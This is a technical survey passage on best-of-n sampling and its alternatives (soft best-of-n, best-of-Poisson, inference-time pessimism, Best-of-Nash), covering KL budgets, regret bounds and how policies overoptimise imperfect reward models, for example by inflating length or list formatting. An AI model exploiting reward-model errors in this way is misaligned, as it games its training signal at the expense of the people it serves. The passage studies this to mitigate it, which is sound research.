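Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, both while the score rose and while it fell. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only like log n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. A KL limit that suits best-of-n may therefore be much too strict for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

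Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that where the peak falls depends mainly on the reward model, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

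The experiment leaves out some errors that matter in practice. The gold labels had no noise, and the gold model belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. The experiment also can't capture cases where human labellers choose responses that only appear to be what they want. The shape of the curve is therefore more useful today than the fitted constants.

### Where the peak lies

Setting the derivative of αd − βd² to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at

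d = α/(2β), or KL = (α/2β)² nats.

The gain there is α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak.

If α/β = 4, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 then gives n ≈ 147.

| n | KL (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 90% |
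| 64 | 3.17 | 99% |
| 147 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |

The curve is flat around its peak, so in this example n = 16 gives 90 per cent of the possible gain with about a ninth of the samples.

The best n is sensitive to the reward model because it grows exponentially with the square of α/β. It is about 6 when α/β is 2, and about 22,000 when α/β is 6.

This sensitivity also makes the peak hard to predict from small n. Dividing the law by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so in principle two measurements determine both constants. Suppose an evaluator measures the gain at n = 4 exactly, but is off at n = 16 by 3 per cent of the peak gain. The estimated peak is then at n ≈ 64 if the second measurement is too low, or n ≈ 545 if it is too high, instead of 147.

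### Two theories of regret

Two recent papers analyze how well best-of-n can do with an imperfect reward model. Both measure *regret*, which is how far best-of-n falls short of a *comparator*, a better policy π* that the operator would like to match. The papers share an author, Adam Block, but reach different conclusions.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure regret in expected true reward. They describe the reward model by its mean squared error on reference responses,

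ε² = E_{y∼π_ref} [ (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² ],

where r̂ is the proxy reward and r* the true reward, both between 0 and R_max. They describe the reference policy by its coverage of the comparator,

C = E_{y∼π*} [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

A smaller C means better coverage. If the comparator picks at random from the best 1 per cent of reference responses, C is 100.

Once n is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

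R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / n + √n · ε.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses to find one as good as the comparator's, so it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from overoptimisation. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's error on returned responses is at most √n · ε. The worst case is a reward model whose errors all fall on a fraction 1/n of the responses, because each of those errors can be as large as √n · ε and a batch of n will often contain one of those responses.

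The n that balances the two terms grows as ε^(−2/3), up to logarithms, and the regret bound then shrinks as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems best-of-n cannot do better than this for any n. They also prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a regret below ¼√C · ε, and that a more elaborate selection rule gets within a constant factor of this limit. They find best-of-n suboptimal because making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller improves its guarantee only about 100 times, while the best possible guarantee improves 1,000 times.

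The difference disappears under *uniform coverage*, which requires the ratio π*/π_ref to be at most a constant C∞ for every response. The first term then shrinks exponentially, as R_max · exp(−n/C∞), so an n of about C∞ log(R_max/ε) is enough to make the regret proportional to ε again, up to a logarithmic factor. But C∞ is often far larger than C. Suppose the comparator behaves like the reference policy, except that one time in a thousand it returns a particular response whose reference probability is one in a million. Then C is about 2 and C∞ is about 1,000.

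Sriraman and Block measure regret in win rate against the reference policy. They describe the reward model by its *pairwise error* ε_pw, which is the probability that r̂ and r* disagree about which of two random reference responses is better. (If only one of them has a tie, that counts as half a disagreement.) Their measure of coverage is

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref} [ max( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − M, 0 ) ],

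the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. For the comparator that picks from the best 1 per cent, it is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero from M = 100 upwards.

Their bound on the regret of best-of-n is a constant times

n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref), with M = n / log(1/ε_pw).

The first term is again the loss from overoptimisation. Selection can make disagreements between the two rewards at most n times as common. The second term is the part of the comparator's behaviour that n draws could not reproduce even with a perfect reward model. M is a little smaller than n because it takes some spare draws to make it nearly certain that the batch contains a suitable response.

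Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any method, there are problems on which its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so it is nearly optimal in the worst case. Another method could still do better on a particular task.

The conclusions differ partly because some concern expected reward and others concern win rate. A very rare response can greatly change expected reward if its reward is high enough, but it hardly changes the win rate, because no response can count for more than one win. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds rely on such responses.

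The measures of reward-model error also differ, and neither pairwise error nor squared error bounds the other. If r̂ is ten times r* for every response, the pairwise error is zero but the squared error may be very large. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can reorder them, making the pairwise error large while the squared error stays small. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

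For ordinary dialogue, their setting fits better. The data consist of comparisons, which don't determine the scale of the reward, so an evaluator can't calculate the squared error without further assumptions. The best argument against this concerns safety. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions anyway. It might win a comparison against a response that gives them immediately, but it is still unacceptable.

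For harmful requests, an operator could therefore have judges mark each response as acceptable or not. With such a yes-or-no reward, expected reward and win rate rank policies in the same order. Best-of-n is then close to optimal under both theories at the right n, if the comparator picks evenly among the acceptable responses.

Neither bound is tight enough to use for choosing n in practice. If a reward model is right about 71 per cent of pairs, its pairwise error is 0.29, and the first term of Sriraman and Block's bound exceeds 1 at n = 3 even if the unknown constant is 1. Regret in win rate cannot exceed 1. The theories are more useful for explaining why the best n varies between prompts. The best n is larger where good responses are rare and smaller where the reward model is unreliable.

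### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL divergence keeps the policy close to the reference policy. How much this protects against a bad reward model depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are.

For the tilted policy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by using a proxy. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so the tilt by the proxy equals the tilt by the true reward times exp(error/β), where β is again the KL coefficient. Overrating a response by one unit makes it 2.7 times as likely, relative to correctly scored responses, at β = 1 and 55 times as likely at β = 0.25. Strictly, only these weights grow exponentially, not the loss as the paper says, because the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

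*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. Consider a policy that returns a response with a reward above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is at least 10 higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If it instead returns a response with a reward above a million once in 100,000 cases, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. With an exponential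 tail, e^(−t), either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also means the average true reward has hardly changed, so the enormous gain in proxy reward comes almost entirely from error. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In that case, if the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

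Best-of-n can't produce these extreme policies at small n because it uses only the order of the rewards. A response with a proxy reward of a million is selected no more often than it would be if its reward were barely above the rest.

A large n can erase the gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to the reference policy's level, because nearly every accepted response then scores highly because of a large error. Best-of-n is equivalent to choosing the threshold at random, with higher thresholds becoming more likely as n grows, so its average true reward also returns to the reference policy's level.

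Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded reward as one remedy. This can help in reinforcement learning, but squashing the existing scores into a fixed range doesn't change which sample best-of-n selects, because the scores stay in the same order.

The same paper looks for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. Using the best one they found for 1 per cent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but they describe the tails of the reward rather than of its error. The independence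 assumption also seems doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ensembles and stronger reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should remove some of the errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and on Reddit summaries. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each one as a reward model five times, again with different seeds.

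The resulting reward models scored almost the same on ordinary accuracy tests. The 25 largest, with 3 billion parameters each, averaged 69.2 per cent on held-out helpfulness comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

Averaging five reward models improved best-of-n. On the summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, the win rate was 85.3 per cent on average for a single reward model, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent for one whose members were pretrained separately. On the helpfulness dialogues at n = 32, with PaLM 2 as the judge, both kinds of ensemble also did better than single reward models, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

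The average is the simplest way to combine the scores, and it usually did about as well as anything else. The median and the minimum need more care, because training on comparisons determines each reward model's scores for a prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ between models. These constants don't affect which response has the highest average, but they can change which has the highest median or minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

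Ensembles can't remove mistakes that all their members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble for reinforcement learning on the helpfulness dialogues, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. Best-of-n usually stays much closer to the reference policy, so it should exploit these shared mistakes less, but it will still favour responses that the ensemble overrates.

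Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, but they used synthetic labels instead of human ones, so Eisenstein's results are the better guide to dialogue.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this limit theoretically. As an ensemble grows, the policy tilted by its average reward approaches the policy tilted by the reward its members share, including any shared bias. Independent errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of members. In the Gaussian example, one reward model has a correlation of 0.61 with true reward. Suppose half of its error variance is shared with the other members. Averaging five reward models then raises the correlation to 0.70, and averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 0.74.

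A better reward model can move the peak to a much larger n. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four reward models and four language models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, with standard errors of at most about two points.

| Reference policy | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
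|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

With the weakest reward model, selecting from 8,192 answers was worse than taking a single random one. With the other three, best-of-n still improved accuracy, and in some combinations accuracy rose over the whole range of n. On one problem the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one, so even a very large n does no harm on problems like it.

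These reward models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well tolerate a larger n. Correct answers to mathematics problems do not depend on taste, so the results may not carry over to dialogue. Huang and colleagues also tried 128 AlpacaEval questions, but the results were too noisy to distinguish best-of-n from their own method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 10,000 on summaries and safety prompts and found it close to the best possible trade-off throughout. But they did not test for overoptimisation, so their result applies only to proxy reward.

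### Choosing n on held-out judgements

Since neither theory nor published curves can give the right n for a new system, the operator has to measure it. The following procedure keeps the number of human judgements manageable:

1. Fix the reference policy, the sampling settings and the reward model. Decide on the largest affordable n, for example 64.
2. Collect about 500 independent held-out prompts that resemble real use.
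3. For each prompt, draw 64 responses, plus one more as the opponent.
4. For n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, find the highest-scoring response among the first n.
5. Have judges make a blind comparison of each distinct winner with the opponent.
6. Calculate the win rate at each n. For each smaller n, also calculate the average difference from the n with the highest win rate, prompt by prompt, and its standard error.
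7. Choose the smallest n whose win rate is within one standard error of the highest.
8. Measure the win rate at that n again on fresh prompts.

Step 5 needs an average of four judgements per prompt for the seven values of n, or about 2,000 in total. The best of 2n responses is equally likely to be in either half of the batch, so each doubling of n produces a new winner only half the time. The subset estimator from the WebGPT paper would give a smoother curve from the same samples, but it requires judging all 64 responses. It makes more sense when a gold reward model or a cheap model judge can score everything. You can also use those scores to compare several candidate reward models without new samples, much as Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest.

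The overlap between winners also makes the comparisons more precise. With 500 prompts and win rates near 75 per cent, the standard error of the difference between n and 2n is at most about 2 points. This is small enough to detect the 5-point gain from n = 8 to n = 16 in the Gaussian example, but not a gain of 1 or 2 points.

Step 7 favours a small n because the curve is usually flat near its peak, so stopping early lowers the win rate only slightly. A small n also limits failures that are too rare to show up in the test, since best-of-n can make a failure at most n times as common. If judges find no serious failure in 500 responses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. Step 8 is necessary because the highest of several noisy win rates is probably an overestimate.

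If the win rate is still rising at n = 64, it is limited by the budget, not by the reward model. The operator can test a larger n but shouldn't extrapolate the win rate to it. If the win rate is no higher than 50 per cent at n = 4, the reward model is probably unsuitable for these prompts, and a larger n is unlikely to help.

If separate curves for groups such as harmless questions and harmful requests peak at very different n, the operator can use a different n for each group. Someone should also read the selected responses at the chosen n, because a judge with the same preferences as the reward model will not penalise features such as excessive length or formatting.

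The chosen n applies only to the system the operator tested. A new reward model, a different temperature or a change in users' prompts can move the peak a long way, so each requires a new measurement.

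## Selection rules that replace the plain maximum

When best-of-n returns too many overrated responses, the operator can either lower n or keep all n samples and change the selection rule so that it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring response. The rules below all choose from n finished responses, so for the same n, generation takes as much compute as in best-of-n.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(c r̂), where r̂ is the proxy reward. At c = 0 this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and as c grows it approaches best-of-n. If c stays fixed while n grows, it approaches the policy tilted by the proxy reward with β = 1/c.

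Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, assume rewards between 0 and 1 and prove that

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ log( n / [1 + (n − 1) e^(−c)] ).

A candidate is most likely to be selected when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, which gives it a probability of 1/[1 + (n − 1) e^(−c)]. A response has n chances to be drawn, so the rule can multiply its probability by at most n/[1 + (n − 1) e^(−c)], the fraction inside the logarithm. At c = 4 and n = 16, a response can become at most 12.6 times as likely, compared with 16 times under best-of-16. The bound is a loose estimate of KL divergence. For c = 4 and a very large n, it gives 4 nats, while the actual KL divergence with calibrated reward is 0.48 nats.

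Their regret bound compares soft best-of-n with a policy that always returns a response with the highest true reward r*. It uses calibrated rewards and measures the reward model's error by

ε_c = (1/c) log E_{y∼π_ref} [ exp( c (r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y))² ) ],

which is close to the mean squared error when c is small and approaches the largest squared error as c grows. The regret is at most

√ε_c (√Ĉ + √C*) + √( 2 log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/n) ) + log(C*)/c.

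Here 1/Ĉ is the probability that a reference response has the highest possible proxy reward, and 1/C* is the same probability for the true reward. The first term is the loss from reward error, the second is the loss from drawing too few samples, and the third is the loss from selecting softly instead of taking the maximum. Plain best-of-n avoids the third term, but its first term depends on the worst reward error.

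The bound explains why an intermediate c can be best, but an operator can't use it to choose c. If the best response has probability 10⁻²⁰, log C* is 46. The last term then exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, unless c is above 46, and the second term requires n above 10²⁰.

Aminian and colleagues tested the rule with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on AttaQ, a set of prompts that invite harmful answers. They drew up to 256 responses per prompt and had a language model judge harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection limited the decline. Using a stronger reward model mattered far more than softening the selection. The plotted scores reach about 0.85 with the stronger model but all lie between about 0.48 and 0.52 with the weak one.

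### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-Poisson reaches almost the same target with one setting. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives the density of the returned response's quantile u,

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1)),

and its mean, which is the win rate under the selecting reward:

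1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum possible at the same win rate, but it is only slightly lower than that of best-of-n. At an 80 per cent win rate, best-of-Poisson uses 4.7 draws on average and has a KL divergence of 0.617 nats, while best-of-4 uses four draws and has a divergence of 0.636 nats. Best-of-Poisson is convenient mainly because its parameter μ can take any value, whereas n must be a whole number.

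The same paper presents HedgeTune, which finds the best setting for best-of-n, soft best-of-n or best-of-Poisson. The operator supplies responses with both proxy and true scores, perhaps from a judge that is impractical to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. For soft best-of-n, this is the c at which proxy quantile and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned responses. At a lower c, returned responses with higher proxy scores still have higher true reward on average, so stronger selection would raise the average true reward.

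HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. The theorem is stated for any true reward, but it can fail unless true reward rises and then falls as the proxy quantile increases. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 80th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and those in the top 0.1 per cent. Best-of-n then returns a good response 10 per cent of the time at n = 1, 27 per cent at n = 5, 5 per cent at n = 50 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000, so the curve has two turning points. An operator should therefore plot the whole curve before trusting HedgeTune's solution.

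In one test, the researchers took 60,000 summaries of a single post and built a true reward that fell as the proxy rose within the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best c gave around 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n. A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, small reward models trained on noisy labels, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning removed the decline under all three rules, including best-of-n. When a reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was c = 0, meaning no selection.

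### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence. Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, targets the policy that maximises

E_{y∼π} [ r̂(x, y) ] − (β/2) E_{y∼π_ref} [ (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)² ].

The second expectation equals C − 1, where C is the coverage measure from the previous section, now applied to π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average reward error on the returned responses is at most √C times the root-mean-square error ε on reference responses. The penalty limits C, and therefore limits how much harm the reward model's errors can do.

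The solution multiplies each reference probability by max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β, where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. To sample from it approximately, the operator takes these steps:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the scores exceed λ by β on average, counting scores below λ as zero excess.
3. Go through a batch of n responses and accept each with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ), or zero if r̂ is below λ.
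4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

The theory uses a fresh batch in step 3, but the experiments reused the first batch and returned the highest-scoring response when the procedure accepted none.

A policy whose weights grow linearly with reward is much easier to sample from than one whose weights grow exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs on the order of ten draws for the χ² policy but may need around 22,000 for the exponentially tilted policy with the same β.

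With enough samples, the regret in expected true reward is at most a constant times

√C ε + βC + ε²/β,

where C is now the coverage of the comparator. Choosing β = ε/√C reduces this to a multiple of √C ε, the best that any method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee. The operator knows neither C nor ε, so β still needs tuning. The advantage over best-of-n is that n can then grow as far as the budget allows without breaking the guarantee. Accuracy can still fall as n grows if it starts out better than the bound.

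The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for Phi-3-Mini as the percentage change in accuracy from the reference policy. The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH (competition problems) and 5 to 6 on MMLU (here, multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry).

| Test and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
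| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The only difference well outside the noise is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model. That comparison gives pessimism an unfair advantage, because the researchers picked the best β but left n at 8,192. With n = 1, best-of-n would have shown zero change, which is within one standard error of pessimism's 0.9.

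All three tests grade answers as right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts little advantage for pessimism with such grading. They expect a larger advantage with finer grading, such as marking the steps of a proof.

### Choosing among the top candidates

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule: draw n responses, keep the top n/M by proxy reward (rounding up), and return one of them at random. As n grows, this approaches sampling from the best 1/M of the reference policy's responses. Its regret in win rate is at most a constant times

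E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + M ε_pw + 1/n,

where E_M and ε_pw are the coverage and pairwise-error measures from the previous section. For plain best-of-n, the reward-error term grows with n. Here it depends on M, and a larger n can only shrink the last term. Sriraman and Block also prove that there are problems on which InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, has many times this rule's regret in win rate.

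This rule has the same target policy as the threshold method rewind-and-repeat, so it also has a low win rate for its KL divergence. Its win rate under the selecting reward is 1 − 1/(2M), at a KL divergence of log M nats. At M = 2 it wins 75 per cent of the time at 0.69 nats, while best-of-4 wins 80 per cent at 0.64. For every M ≥ 2, best-of-2M has a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than this rule.

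### Why robustness and KL efficiency rank the rules differently

A selection rule that is inefficient in KL divergence can still protect better against a faulty reward model. The table compares four policies with the same 80 per cent win rate, assuming a calibrated reward and a judge who agrees with it.

| Policy | KL (nats) | C | Largest increase in any response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
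| Exponential tilt | 0.62 | 2.44 | 4.8 times |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 2.29 | 4.0 times |
| Linear weights above a cutoff | 0.70 | 2.22 | 3.3 times |
| Top 40 per cent, equally likely | 0.92 | 2.50 | 2.5 times |

The exponential tilt has the lowest possible KL divergence, the linear rule has the lowest possible C, and choosing evenly from the top 40 per cent minimizes the largest increase in any response's probability. Best-of-4 comes second or close to it by every measure except the last.

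If the scores are wrong by modest amounts everywhere, C is the relevant measure. If a few rare responses have absurdly high scores, the largest increase matters more. For example, the reward model from the previous section gives its highest scores to a kind of nonsense that makes up 0.1 per cent of reference responses. With that model, best-of-16 returns nonsense 1.6 per cent of the time. Choosing from the top eighth of a large batch returns it 0.8 per cent of the time, with almost the same proxy win rate (93.8 per cent against 94.1). The top-eighth rule nevertheless has the higher KL divergence, at 2.08 nats against 1.84 for best-of-16. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n returns nonsense 63 per cent of the time, while the top-eighth rule still returns it 0.8 per cent of the time.

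### Five candidates under three rules

Suppose a batch contains five responses, A to E, with proxy rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Best-of-5 returns A. The other rules use c = 4, β = 0.2 and M = 2.5.

For soft best-of-n, the weights exp(4r̂) are 36.6, 24.5, 11.0, 5.0 and 3.3. Dividing by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

For pessimism, the cutoff is λ = 0.433. Only A, B and C exceed it, by 0.467, 0.367 and 0.167. These excesses add up to 1, which averages to 0.2 over all five candidates, the value set by β. They are also the target probabilities, which rejection sampling matches approximately.

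For the third rule, n/M = 2, so it picks A or B with equal probability.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | True reward if all scores are right | True reward if A is really worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Soft best-of-5 | 46% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Pessimism | 47% | 37% | 17% | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Top two | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

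The order of the last three rules could change with other settings, but hedging does worse than the plain maximum whenever the scores are right. In this batch, picking from the top two beats always returning A only if the chance that A is so badly overrated exceeds one in seven.

Some rules also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score raises A's share to 64 per cent under soft best-of-n and 60 per cent under pessimism, but does not change it under the top-two rule. Converting scores to quantiles first, as Aminian and colleagues did with 256 samples per prompt, avoids this dependence.

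Phan and colleagues give a sample-based upper bound on the KL divergence, equal to log n minus the average entropy of the selection probabilities. The bound extends to all these rules because picking a candidate uniformly at random would reproduce the reference policy. For this batch, log n minus the entropy is 0.31 nats for soft best-of-n, 0.59 for pessimism and 0.92 for the top two.

### Using more than the reward scores

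An unusual response with a high score is a natural suspect. Jinnai and colleagues proposed a rule in 2024 that borrows from minimum-Bayes-risk decoding, a method from machine translation that returns the candidate most similar to the rest. Their rule returns the response with the highest value of

r̂(x, yᵢ) + (w/n) Σⱼ s(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where s measures the similarity of two responses and w is the tuning parameter. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, explain that the added term aims to keep the policy close to the reference policy in Wasserstein distance. That distance takes account of how different the responses are from one another, which KL divergence ignores. Jinnai's group also tried adding the response's log-probability under the reference policy. Neither term can detect a fault that most of the candidates share.

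Wang's group generalises the second idea. Their rule, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the reward and the log-probabilities that several language models assign to it, then applies soft best-of-n to the scores. They set the weights by gradient ascent on a small sample with known answers. A weight can become negative, which helps when a scorer is wrong more often than chance.

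The GSM8K experiment used four small language models as scorers and 200 questions for calibration. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over n from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column gives accuracy with whichever uncalibrated score worked best.

| Reference policy | No selection | Best-of-n | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
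| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Returning the candidate with the highest combined score did better than sampling in every row, though the difference for Phi-3.5-mini is within the noise. Most of the benefit therefore came from a better score, which plain best-of-n can use just as well. SLOP didn't improve on best-of-n with Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models.

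Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the caution of the rule to each prompt. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and give each candidate the weight

[1 + (α − 1) r̂/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is a temperature. The weights are exponential as α approaches 1 and linear at α = 2. The rule sets α from the top √n scores, using the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring the tail of a distribution:

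κ̂ = average of log[ (1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎) ] over the top K scores, and α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀).

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score and κ₀ is another setting. A large κ̂ suggests that many responses score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues use the term for rewards without an upper limit.

In tests on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and the AlpacaFarm instruction set, Best-of-Tails avoided the decline of best-of-n at large n and reached higher true rewards than pessimism. The comparison with pessimism may be unfair, because Hsu and colleagues' printed formula for that rule leaves out the cutoff, which makes the weights proportional to the scores. If the scores are uniformly distributed, this gives exactly the best-of-2 policy, however many samples the operator draws. Hsu and colleagues also warn that κ̂ is noisy below about 50 samples, and at n = 16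 it is computed from only five scores.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

Every rule so far assumes that one number can rank the responses. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such number exists. This can happen in a group even when each member has a consistent ranking. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) handles this case with a model that compares two responses directly and estimates how often people would prefer the first.

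The Best-of-Nash rule draws n responses, compares every pair, and samples from a probability distribution over them. It chooses the distribution so that none of the n responses beats it more than half the time. This distribution is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response and the preferred one wins. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the equilibrium with less computation. It starts with equal weights, repeatedly raises the weights of responses that do well against the current distribution, and averages the resulting distributions.

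If one candidate beats all the others, the equilibrium is that candidate. Best-of-Nash therefore gives the same result as best-of-n whenever the comparisons follow from a single score and no candidates tie for first place.

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium can be a poor choice for raising win rate against the reference policy. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent, and the reference policy produces all three equally often. Always returning A gives a win rate of 60 per cent. The equilibrium returns A and B one time in six each and C the rest of the time, which gives a win rate of 50 per cent. No opponent can beat the equilibrium more than half the time, whereas a policy that always returns A loses to C 60 per cent of the time. Against a fixed opponent, a better rule is to pick the candidate with the highest average win probability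 against that opponent's responses.

Hosseini and colleagues measure success by the *duality gap*, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. They prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3ε C_uni, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model and C_uni is one divided by the probability of the least likely response. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the guarantee requires n to be several times C_uni, which is impossible for responses of ordinary length.

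Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and n = 64. A language model judged each response against the dataset's reference answer.

| Rule | TL;DR summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

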